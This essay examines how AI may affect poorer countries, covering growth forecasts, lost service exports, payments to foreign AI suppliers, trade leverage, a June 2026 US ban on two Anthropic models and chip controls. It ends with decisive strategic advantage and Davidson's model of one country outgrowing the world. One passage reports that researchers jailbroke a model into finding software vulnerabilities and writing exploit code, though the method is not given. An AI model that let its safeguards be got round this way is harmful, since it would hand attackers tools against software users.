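Open-weight models offer more independence because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model, run it and adapt it to a local language. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy the way the US government in effect switched off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Several leading open-weight models are Chinese. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, note that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have narrowed the gap with American developers, and that open releases can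 reduce the need for the best hardware.

A large open-weight model still needs powerful chips, which the user has to own or rent, but small models can run on a phone. Entrepreneurs in Kenya, where network connections are unreliable, worked out ways to build models that run on the device, and now find demand for them around the world. Developers like these have reason to give up some performance, because a model in a data centre is useless whenever the connection fails.

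According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, developing countries can benefit from AI without building huge all-purpose models, but they have to adapt the tools they import to local languages and institutions. The UN's scientific panel on AI likewise concluded in a November 2026 brief that frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity.

A country can also gain from AI without using it, if foreign producers use it to make cheaper goods and services. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD working paper, includes this effect in a model of OECD and G20 economies. It projects that AI will raise annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points over the next decade, depending on the country. Countries that adopt AI slowly gain from cheaper imports, but they need to adopt it to stay competitive, especially in the industries it affects most.

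Karthik Tadepalli, a former development economist, argues in *Six takes on AI and global development* (2026) that poor countries could catch up by importing equipment with AI built in, such as self-driving tractors and crop-spraying drones. A farmer could use such a tractor without learning everything its designers know. Tadepalli considers financing these purchases the main obstacle.

Finally, people may benefit from discoveries that others make with AI. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins, already helps researchers look for drugs against cancer and Alzheimer's disease, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. People can benefit from such discoveries without using AI themselves, but their access depends on the conditions that delayed HIV treatment, such as prices, patents and clinics. Researchers also have to work on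 the right problems, and a drug company with excellent AI may still ignore a disease that affects only people who can't pay.

### Who uses AI so far

Microsoft estimates that 15.1% of the world's people used generative AI in the first half of 2025, 16.3% in the second half and 17.8% in early 2026. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are among the heaviest users, though they don't lead in developing it. But both are rich and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, have invested heavily in fast internet and digital training, so they aren't typical of countries that don't build AI.

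AI use rises strongly with national income. Anthropic (2025) compared use of its Claude models across countries, giving a country a score of 1 if its share of use equalled its share of the working-age population. Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. These figures cover only one company's products, so they may miss people who prefer free or Chinese models. People in low-use countries were more likely than those in high-use countries to delegate whole tasks to Claude rather than work through them with it.

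Within poor countries, a small group of professionals gets most of the benefit from AI. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), Rachel Yuting Fan and Ha Minh Nguyen estimate that the time AI currently saves is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. They also measure how concentrated this value is, with scores near 1 meaning that almost all of it arises in a small professional group. Developing economies scored close to 1, while high-income economies averaged 0.4 to 0.5. The benefits spread more slowly in countries where English is not an official language.

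The economist Daniel Björkegren, who wrote *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (2026) with David Lagakos and Mitchell VanVuren, offers an explanation for this concentration in his essay *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*. Firms in rich countries mostly give AI to managers, technicians and professionals who already know what needs doing and can check the result. These workers make up 41% of the workforce in high-income countries but less than 10% in low- and middle-income countries. Poorer countries also keep fewer digital records, so AI systems have less information about their shops, farms and clinics.

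### What the forecasts assume

Cerutti and colleagues, who wrote their paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), start with an assumption about how much AI will raise American productivity in ten years: 1.5% in a low case and 4.3% in a high case. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They then scale the gain for each region:

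regional gain = US gain × relative preparedness × relative exposure × access

Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77, and low-income countries average 0.35. Exposure is the share of workers in jobs whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do. It is up to 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Access equals 1 if a country can get the technology freely.

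The productivity gains then go into a model of the world economy in which firms invest and trade. In the high case, output after ten years is 5.4% higher in the United States than it would have been without AI, 4.4% higher in the European Union and Switzerland, 3.5% higher in China and 2.7% higher in low-income countries. The gains in the low case are about a third as large.

Much of the gap between rich and poor countries follows directly from the formula. Even if a low-income country had the same mix of jobs as the United States, its preparedness score would limit it to 45% of the American productivity gain. The index measures things that clearly matter, but the paper doesn't test whether half the score brings half the benefit. So its conclusion that AI will widen the gap between countries is plausible, but closer to an assumption than a finding.

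Another scenario halves the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China, because they can't get enough advanced chips or other AI technology. Their output gains shrink by about one percentage point on average. As a rough estimate, a country's full productivity gain therefore adds about two points to its output. A low-income country's total gain is 2.7%, so the remaining 0.7 points or so must come from AI use elsewhere, through trade and investment.

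By the same calculation, a low-income country that raised its preparedness to the emerging-market average of 0.50 would increase its productivity gain by 43%, adding almost one point to its output. In this model, a large improvement in domestic conditions would be worth about as much as avoiding a severe restriction on access. A country would still need both, because the formula multiplies preparedness by access.

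Economists at the WTO expect much larger gains. In *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could raise world trade by 34% to 37% and world output by 12% to 13% by 2040. If the technological gaps between countries persist, output in low-income economies would rise by 8%. Nova News reported that incomes in richer economies would rise by about 14% in that scenario. If poorer countries halve the gap in digital infrastructure and policy and partly catch up in how productively they use AI, the gain in low-income economies would be 15%.

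| Scenario | Gain in rich economies | Gain in low-income economies |
|---|---|---|
| IMF model, low case, after ten years | 1.8% (United States) | 0.9% |
| IMF model, high case, after ten years | 5.4% (United States) | 2.7% |
| WTO model, gaps persist, by 2040 | About 14% | 8% |
| WTO model, poorer countries catch up, by 2040 | Little changed | 15% |

The WTO's figures cover about 15 years, which explains part of the difference. A gain of 8% over 15 years averages about 0.5% a year, still roughly twice the IMF's high case for low-income countries. Bacchetta and colleagues say they are optimistic because they rely on recent studies that found larger productivity gains and because they expect AI to make trade itself cheaper.

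The increase from 8% to 15% overstates what a poor country's government could achieve alone through better policy, because the scenarios also differ in which workers AI helps most. In the first, "advanced AI" mainly helps highly skilled workers, most of whom live in rich countries. In the catch-up scenario, "basic AI" gives larger gains to workers with low and medium skills. A government in a poor country can build internet cables, but it can't decide which kind of worker the world's AI companies will help most.

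The World Bank's figures look more favourable to poor countries because they count jobs rather than forecast output. AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 18.7% in high-income countries, according to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026). Only 4.5% of jobs in the poorer group are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in the richer one. The gap in benefits is much smaller than the gap in the IMF's measure of exposure, which includes jobs that AI might replace as well as those it might improve. But the World Bank's count shows potential benefits, and the IMF's preparedness index is meant to estimate how much of that potential countries will realise.

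Other researchers mostly agree with the IMF about which countries will gain first. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements, found that AI most benefits industries that depend on knowledge and skilled labour, which favours advanced economies in the short run. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, in *AI and the global productivity divide*, also expect low-income countries to benefit less, because they have few knowledge-intensive services and weak digital infrastructure.

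The size of the gains is much less certain than their distribution. Cerutti and colleagues compare two estimates that use the same method. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 6.8%. The estimates differ mainly because Acemoglu assumes AI will profitably change 4.6% of tasks, while Aghion and Bunel assume 30%. Acemoglu's estimate now looks too cautious, because AI systems have since learned to plan, use tools and complete long tasks. More capable AI would raise the gains in every country that can use it, but it would also threaten more of the work that poorer countries sell abroad.

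### Losing service exports

Call centres, bookkeeping and routine programming have let poorer countries earn money from rich ones without building factories. African governments have pursued this work, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*. People who work remotely for companies in rich countries earn two to four times as much as they would in manufacturing.

Hicks's rule that a country's progress hurts its trading partners when it improves the production of what the country imports applies to AI. If AI lets an American company answer its own customers' calls cheaply, the company stops buying that service from the Philippines. Americans gain from the lower cost, but Filipinos lose export income even if they can use the same AI. Better AI skills in the Philippines may help a call centre there survive, but they can't restore American demand for its services.

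Tadepalli considers growth through such exports "dead". He also thinks it was overrated from the start, because few countries could have copied India's success. He warns that his views on the subject are worth very little, and his post gives no employment figures for this claim. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its speed is harder to predict, because companies may keep human staff for difficult calls, and lower prices may lead them to buy more of some services.

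The loss depends on how much a country earns from exporting such services and what else it can sell. A country that trained a generation of graduates for call centres could lose a great deal, at least until those graduates find other work.

Countries can also lose income that doesn't appear in their exports. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Arul Murugan, 2026) measures how much of the work in 141 countries AI could affect. Tajikistan's exposure is below average, but money sent home by workers in Russia equals 37% of its GDP, and Russian jobs are highly exposed. Counting this income raises Tajikistan's exposure above average.

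### Paying foreign suppliers

AI may lower incomes even where businesses sell only to local customers. Suppose an accounting firm in São Paulo replaces a bookkeeper who costs 100 with an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) and pays a foreign supplier 20 for it. The firm saves 80. But if the bookkeeper finds no other paid work, the country gets the same accounting work as before and sends 20 abroad. It then gains only if cheaper accounting leads to enough extra production to more than offset that payment.

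The IMF's model treats AI as a rise in productivity that countries get without paying a foreign supplier, and it has no foreign ownership of companies, so it leaves out gains that flow abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI may shift income from workers to the shareholders of companies that develop or use it. If many of those shareholders live in the countries that build AI, part of a poorer country's productivity gain will go to those countries.

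*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that has to pay for imported AI agents. One sector makes tradable products, another provides local services, and a third does work that only people can do, such as personal care. Workers who lose their jobs to AI look for other jobs, which pushes wages down. Once wages reach the lowest level people will accept, workers who then lose their jobs are left without paid work.

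The country must also earn enough abroad to pay its AI suppliers. When exports and imports balance, its total income E is

E = (1 − μ_T) × Y_T / (γ_T + γ_N × μ_N)

Y_T is the output of the tradable sector. The country spends a share γ_T of its income on tradable goods and γ_N on local services. The tradable sector pays a share μ_T of its revenue to foreign AI suppliers, and the local services sector pays μ_N.

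Suppose a country produces 30 units of tradable goods, spends 30% of its income on them and 40% on local services, and imports no AI. Its income is 30/0.30, or 100. If local service firms start paying 10% of their revenue to foreign AI suppliers, 4% of the country's income goes to AI imports, and income falls to 30/0.34, or about 88. Tradable output would have to grow by about 13% to bring income back to 100.

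People might still be able to buy more than before because local services have become cheaper, but this depends on the price of the agents. With Brazilian data and wages already at their floor, Levy Yeyati's equations imply that more AI in local services reduces what residents can consume unless an agent costs less than about 15% of what the same human work costs. The limit is higher in the tradable sector, at about 66%, because lower costs let exporters sell more abroad and the extra sales help pay for the agents.

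The price of AI services therefore depends heavily on competition between suppliers. If suppliers keep more than about 15% of the saving from replacing human work, their price can't fall below the limit for local services, however cheap AI becomes to run. If they kept 7%, within the range Nordhaus estimated for American innovators, agents would meet the 15% limit once they cost the supplier less than about 9% of the human cost. Falling computing costs make that likely for many tasks. A supplier without competitors could keep far more of the saving. Open-weight models help prevent this because many companies can offer the same model.

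These thresholds are not forecasts for Brazil, because the data predate generative AI and nobody has measured how much of the saving suppliers keep. The result also holds only if wages cannot fall further. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a typical Latin American economy in which about half the workers have informal jobs. In that model, informal work cushions the effect of imported AI, because someone who moves from an accounting firm to a street stall may earn much less but still produces something.

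### Is last year's AI good enough?

An older AI system is probably good enough for many purposes. A nurse who checks a diagnosis with one benefits if its advice is better than what was available before, even if hospitals elsewhere have a newer version. The need is large in Kenya, which has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States. Kenyans also settle about 90% of disputes outside the formal courts, so cheap legal help could reach people who would never have hired a lawyer.

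A company that competes with foreign users of AI can become much more productive and still lose business. Suppose a firm in Manila charges $5 to process an insurance claim, and last year's AI lets it cut the price to $3. If an American insurer can use this year's AI to do the same work for $1, the firm loses the contract. A hospital in Manila that uses last year's AI for its own paperwork still keeps the saving. The frontier premium, meaning the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives, therefore matters most to countries that sell work that AI does well.

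A delay also leaves a country's income further behind when the leading economies grow faster. If a country is always three years behind, its income stays at about 94% of the leader's when growth is 2% a year, but at only about 75% when growth is 10%. The Coefficient Giving essay *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* applies this reasoning to a future in which AI greatly accelerates growth. People in the delayed country may still be getting richer every year.

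Cheap AI doesn't help people who lack the electricity or internet access to use it. Bacchetta and colleagues report that only about one in five people in low-income economies has internet access. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, according to Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*. A 13-fold fall in the price of a model makes little difference to a school whose main cost is getting connected.

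Connection alone may not be enough either. Björkegren suggests imagining millions of data scientists sent to help small farmers. They would probably achieve little, because most of those farms aren't held back by a lack of information. A farmer who learns the ideal amount of fertiliser still has to buy it. For the same reason, better AI might add little in places that already make poor use of their educated workers.

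But Björkegren also argues that very cheap AI could change this. Spending a few cents on computing may make sense for problems that never justified paying a professional. A small manufacturer could get product designs that once required a team of engineers. Fully automated systems might help less educated workers most, because a shopkeeper could ask for a complete marketing plan without knowing how to write one. Poorer countries may also resist AI less, since they have fewer professional rules that forbid such uses and their residents worry less about losing jobs to it. But weak rules can also leave patients with nowhere to complain when medical AI makes a mistake.

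Governments can affect which of these outcomes they get, though not cheaply. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that many have too much debt to pay for an AI industry of their own, but can still improve governance and the conditions that help businesses use AI. Foreign governments can raise the cost by restricting trade. Restrictions on trade in AI-related goods rose from 130 in 2012 to 500 in 2024, and some tariffs reach 45%, according to Nation Thailand's *AI could boost global trade by 40% by 2040*. Björkegren advises poorer countries to make sure they can choose between several suppliers of models and data centres, which would lower prices and leave them less exposed if one supplier cut them off.

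## Can a leader withhold its technology or exploit others' dependence on it?

Most forecasts of AI's effects on poorer countries assume that foreign suppliers will sell to anyone who can pay. In the IMF's model, severely restricted access would lower these countries' output by about one percentage point. A government may restrict access to keep a technology from its rivals, as the United States does with advanced chips. It may also let foreigners come to depend on a technology and then threaten to cut them off unless they make concessions.

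### How trade creates power

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed such threats in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Any government can stop trade at its own border. If that would hurt its trading partner much more than itself, it can demand something in return for letting trade continue. The dependent country may give way before trade is interrupted, so trade statistics may not show this power. Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a state uses trade to build up stocks and buys from reliable partners. Writing on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen sees the same behaviour today in countries that stockpile rare earths and try to make their own semiconductors.

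Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). A country is sensitive to a foreign decision if the decision hurts it before it can change its own policies, and vulnerable if the decision still hurts after it has adapted as well as it can. Suppose a foreign company cuts off two hospitals from an AI model that helps with diagnosis. The first switches to an open-weight model within a week, but the second has no computers that could run one. Both are sensitive to the cutoff, but only the second is vulnerable, and it would concede much more to get the service back.

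Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks became concentrated in a few hubs and the imbalances between countries grew. Keohane and Nye had expected several hubs, and imbalances that shrank as other countries filled the gaps. Newcomers to a network usually connect to the members that already have the most connections. Banks, for example, send payment instructions through a service called SWIFT because other banks use it, and a bank that left on its own would lose contact with the rest. Many of these hubs are in the United States and other rich countries, which led innovation when the networks grew.

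Companies built the hubs to save money, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it for other purposes. It can monitor what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that also threatened foreign firms, including some with no American offices. The threat was serious largely because so much of the world's finance runs through the United States. France's finance minister complained that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

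A state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that let it order the hub's operators to hand over information or cut off other states. In 2019, according to Farrell and Newman, the United States could make American internet companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for making them cut off other states. In financial messaging, it could do both as long as its allies agreed.

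The theory doesn't apply to goods that many suppliers sell without a shared network. AI models only partly fit that description. Few companies make the best ones, but users don't all need the same one, unlike banks, which need a common messaging service. A state therefore gains less power by cutting off access to one model than by cutting off access to a payment network, unless the alternative models are much worse.

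### Do threatened countries find substitutes?

In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) turn Hirschman's idea into a measure. For each type of good, they compare how much the target imports from the coercing country with how much the coercing country imports from the target. They divide the difference by the good's trade elasticity, because a threat is weaker if buyers can easily switch suppliers, and then average across goods.

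Suppose country B buys 80% of its chips from A, and A buys 10% of its chips from B. With an elasticity of 2, chips contribute (0.8 − 0.1)/2, or 0.35, to A's power over B. If clothing had the same import shares but an elasticity of 10, it would contribute only 0.07. This is why Taiwan has considerable power over much larger economies that depend on its semiconductors. By this measure, China has more influence over its trading partners than expected from its economic size, and the United States has less, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). But the measure covers trade from 2001 to 2021, before foreigners started to rely on American AI models.

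Liu and Yang found that when a country's power over another rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), contacts and negotiations between the two rose by 38.4% on average the following year. The increase was about half as large for a typical pair. The link was stronger for goods that are hard to replace, as Hirschman's theory predicts. But the contacts ranged from offers to talk to military threats, and Liu and Yang couldn't tell what would have happened without them. The result is good evidence that unequal dependence leads to bargaining, but it doesn't measure what the weaker country gave up.

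The usual reply to fears of coercion is that threats encourage countries to find other suppliers. Liu and Yang tested this with close elections, because a narrow result that changes country A's government can suddenly worsen its relations with country B for reasons unrelated to B's own politics. They found that when relations worsened, B gained power over A, mainly by importing less from it. A one-standard-deviation worsening in relations moved B's power over A from the median to the 85th percentile.

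Governments therefore respond to the risk of coercion, but responding costs them money. If B replaces A's machines with worse or more expensive ones, B's people lose part of their gains from trade even if A never carries out a threat.

It can also take years to find a substitute. In 2010 China halted exports of rare earths to Japan during a territorial dispute. Japan had been buying about 87% of its rare earths from China, which controlled 97% of world production. Japan then helped to finance an Australian producer, and by the end of the decade China's share of its rare earth imports had fallen to around 60%. European governments had much less success getting around the American sanctions on Iran. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a payment channel called INSTEX to allow trade with Iran without dollars. It completed a single transaction before closing in 2023. Japan needed only one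 new producer, but INSTEX could not protect firms that also wanted to do business in the United States.

### Does economic dependence change political loyalties?

A leader may gain influence without threatening anyone, because countries that benefit from its growth have reason to support it. Kleinman, Liu and Redding (2024), in *International Friends and Enemies*, tested whether countries move politically closer to the trading partners whose growth helps them. They calculated how much each country's real income changes when another country becomes 1% more productive, using the kind of trade model that produced the small estimates of China's effect on other countries. They call the growing country an economic friend if the effect is positive and an enemy if it is negative.

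Using data on 143 countries from 1970 to 2012, Kleinman and colleagues estimated that a 1% rise in one country's productivity raised another's income by only about 0.001% on average. The effect was negative in about 30% of pairs of countries, often because both sold the same raw materials. The researchers then compared changes in these effects with changes in how similarly the two countries voted in the United Nations General Assembly.

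Comparing trade with votes isn't enough to show cause and effect, because countries may trade more after they become political friends. One way Kleinman and colleagues dealt with this was to use China's rapid growth after its 1978 reforms, because that growth had mostly domestic causes. From 1980 trade patterns, they calculated how much each country would have gained if China had doubled its productivity. Countries with larger calculated gains moved closer to China in their voting over the next 30 years.

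Their other approach used the cost of air freight, which fell by a factor of ten between 1955 and 2004. This helped pairs of countries with a long sea route but a short flight between them much more than pairs with a direct sea route. Because that difference comes from geography, the resulting growth in trade is unlikely to be the result of political friendship. Pairs whose economic ties grew because of cheaper flights voted more alike, formed more alliances and were less likely to regard each other as rivals.

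The effects were modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in a country's dependence on Chinese growth was associated with its voting shifting 0.26 standard deviations towards China. A correction meant to isolate cause and effect roughly doubled that estimate. In the air freight test, the corrected shift was 0.094 standard deviations. In the simplest version of the China test, dependence explained only about 5% of the variation in countries' voting changes, according to the working paper by Kleinman and colleagues.

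China also gave loans and aid to many of the countries that came to depend on it, which could have influenced their votes but is much less likely to explain the air freight result. The evidence that economic dependence changes political alignment is therefore fairly strong, although a vote at the United Nations may have little consequence for the government casting it. The study also measures support for partners whose growth is beneficial, which is different from giving in to threats. It suggests that a leader can win support by sharing its gains and may lose some of that support by withholding them.

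### The access ban of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and repairing security flaws in software. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

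According to Anthropic, the government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic obeyed the order the day it arrived, but objected that the flaw was narrow and that other models could do the same things. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and every model tested could also write the code. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process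 based on technical facts.

Most of what is known about the flaw comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down. But if its tests were right, the order did little to protect anyone, because a foreign attacker could have used a Chinese model instead.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. He wrote publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

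The known losses to users were small because the two models had been out for only three days and other models remained available. After Fable 5 returned, the new filter blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

Organisations that relied on Mythos 5 for security work had more to lose, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities. American organisations regained access first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the government approved access for some of them on 26 June, and that Mythos 5 was still limited to selected American organisations when Fable 5 returned worldwide.

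The order covered all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes foreign governments as "scrambling to respond".

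The government did not publicly demand anything from other countries in return for restoring access, so this was withholding technology rather than coercion. It was also clumsy, because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality and the order therefore hurt American users as much as foreign ones. If AI companies learn to verify nationality quickly, a government could cut off one country while harming its own citizens much less, and its threats to do so would be more credible.

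### Was OpenAI asked or ordered?

On 26 June, while the Anthropic models were still offline, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners. Accounts differ on why it went to so few. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company limited the release at the government's "request" and told the government who the partners were. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each name. *The Federal Gate* (Park, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

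Winter-Levy and co-authors write both that the government "barred" OpenAI from releasing the model publicly and that it "appeared to strong-arm" the company. The second, milder wording fits the evidence better. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its decision voluntary, and nobody has pointed to a legal order like the one Anthropic received. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its best models, so it had good reason to agree.

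OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and "global partners" who need them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the new practice as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. A foreign hospital or bank would find it hard to plan around such a system because it can't know what would get it approved or how to appeal a rejection.

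### Chip controls

Governments can also withhold the hardware that AI needs. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan. US officials justified the rules mainly by citing the military uses of advanced computing. The government has since tightened some and loosened others.

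Such controls can affect countries that are not the target. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have given about 18 close allies almost unrestricted access to AI chips and capped sales to most other countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. A company in India or Poland could have faced a limit on its computing power because of the rivalry between the United States and China. The Trump administration announced in May that it was abandoning the rule, before most of it had taken effect.

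Cutting off a country's supply of chips hurts it more slowly than cutting off its access to a particular model, but the harm may last longer. Chips the country has already bought keep working, so a ban mainly hurts when the country needs more or better ones. But very few companies can make comparable chips, and copying their factories takes many years. Access to a model in a foreign data centre can end within hours, as it did in June 2026, but a competitor may be able to match the model within months, partly through distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs).

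### Counter-leverage

The United States also depends on foreign suppliers for its AI industry. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC needs these machines to make the chips that American companies use to train AI models. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are needed to make many electronic and military products. In principle, any of these suppliers could disrupt the whole supply chain.

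China has used this position successfully. In 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Car factories in several countries soon ran short. In a deal that summer, China agreed to resume supplies, and the United States lifted new restrictions on selling chip-design software to Chinese companies, which were behind in making advanced chips.

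Smaller allies would find this harder. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's sales to TSMC, it would damage its most valuable technology company and cut the supply of chips to its own economy. ASML's most advanced machines also contain light sources made in California, so the United States could retaliate directly. Taiwan relies on American support against China. The Dutch and Japanese governments have mostly used their control over chipmaking equipment to help the United States, by adding their own restrictions on sales to China in 2023. That control may still protect them, since an American government would hesitate to cut off a country whose machines it needs, but it probably gives them much less power to demand new benefits.

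Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that countries can also protect themselves by using frontier AI heavily, because AI companies would then lose more by cutting them off. The companies would have a stronger reason to object, but in June 2026 Anthropic objected and still had to obey. Heavy use also makes a country more vulnerable if it doesn't keep an alternative ready, as Hirschman's argument implies. Forethought's other suggestions include hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access.

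Some countries may decide that relying on one superpower is still their best choice. Chatham House, a British think tank, points out that this reliance gives them advanced technology quickly without the cost of developing it. But they have few options if the superpower's priorities change, and they may have to accept its standards and rules. The appeal depends heavily on how much better the superpower's AI is than what they could get elsewhere.

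### Four futures for countries without frontier models

Winter-Levy and co-authors organise this uncertainty into four scenarios by combining two variables, the speed of AI progress and the frontier premium. They describe "Chokepoint World" as fast progress with a large premium. The other three seem, from their names, to fit the remaining combinations.

Extending the earlier calculation about delays to all four scenarios shows how much the differences could matter. The calculation assumes that the leader's income grows by 2% a year when progress is slow and by 10% when it is fast, and that the follower is either half a year or three years behind. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Carnegie.

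| Scenario | Speed of progress | Delay | Follower's income, as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Half a year | 99% |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Half a year | 95% |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Three years | 94% |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Three years | 75% |

When progress is slow and cheap systems are nearly as good as the best ones, a leader gains little by withholding its models. A country without frontier models would then do best to concentrate on skills, electricity and getting businesses to use AI, as with most earlier technologies.

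Fast progress with a small premium would also make it hard for any state to control access, but countries would have less time to adjust to losses such as those of call centres. Governments would need to help workers change jobs and firms reorganise much faster than they have in the past.

If progress is slow but the best systems stay well ahead, the leader can decide which countries get them and which have to use something worse. In countries denied access, exporters that compete with foreign users of the best systems would suffer most, and their governments might offer political support in exchange for access.

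In the Chokepoint World scenario, one or a few companies develop systems that others can't copy, and the American lead over China grows quickly. Winter-Levy and co-authors expect the US government to increasingly restrict the strongest systems as their military and hacking abilities grow. Allies might negotiate access for some government agencies, but their publics would not get it. A leader's decisions would matter most to people abroad in this scenario.

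Winter-Levy and co-authors acknowledge that the two variables are not independent. A lag of half a year, like that of the leading open models in July 2025, means a larger difference in quality when models improve faster. The premium also differs between uses, so a country's farmers could face one scenario while its software exporters face another.

Winter-Levy and co-authors recommend looking for leverage at chokepoints, which they consider valuable in almost every scenario. They give the example of Taiwan, which would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. This advice is reasonable for a country with a strong electronics or machinery industry, but Ghana or Bolivia can't expect to become indispensable to chipmaking within a decade. Such countries have a better chance of limiting the damage from being cut off. If a hospital system can already run an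 open-weight model on computers it controls, it can switch to that model when it loses a foreign supplier, and it loses only the difference in quality between the two. Without that preparation, it loses the whole service until it finds a replacement.

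## Could a lead in advanced AI grow too large for interdependence to matter?

The best argument for the strong claim, that one state's lead decides how people elsewhere live, is that advanced AI could remove two protections that other countries now have. A downloaded open-weight model protects a hospital from a cutoff only while such models stay reasonably close to the best ones, and Taiwan has leverage only while the leader needs its chips. AI already helps to develop better AI. If it comes to do most of that research, a country a few months ahead could widen its lead by improving its AI faster than its rivals. If AI and robots also replaced human workers, the leader could expand its economy without foreign labour or customers, and other countries would have little left to bargain with.

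Earlier technologies such as the steam engine could not improve themselves, and Britain's cotton mills still needed foreign cotton and foreign buyers. The small effects in trade models and the steady spread of ideas between rich countries reflect those earlier technologies, so they can't rule out an AI lead large enough to make interdependence unimportant.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The best-known name for this idea is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns capability, so a leader could have such an advantage and never use it.

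Bostrom argues that whether a lead is decisive depends largely on how long it is compared with the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A rival three months behind would not have begun a week-long takeoff by the time the leader finished, but would go through a 20-year takeoff almost alongside the leader. Nobody can yet measure how fast a takeoff would be, so a lead that looks trivial today could turn out to be decisive or irrelevant.

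### How one economy could outgrow all the others

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines how a country might come to dominate others without military force, by growing until it produced nearly all of the world's output. Davidson calls the analysis speculative and does not consider whether other states would go to war to prevent this.

When all countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots able to do people's mental and physical work, would break this pattern. Today an economy can turn its output into machines but not into workers. With AGI it could also build workers, whose output would pay for more workers, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI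 to speed up growth much.

Davidson illustrates the idea with a formula for a country's output Y after t years:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

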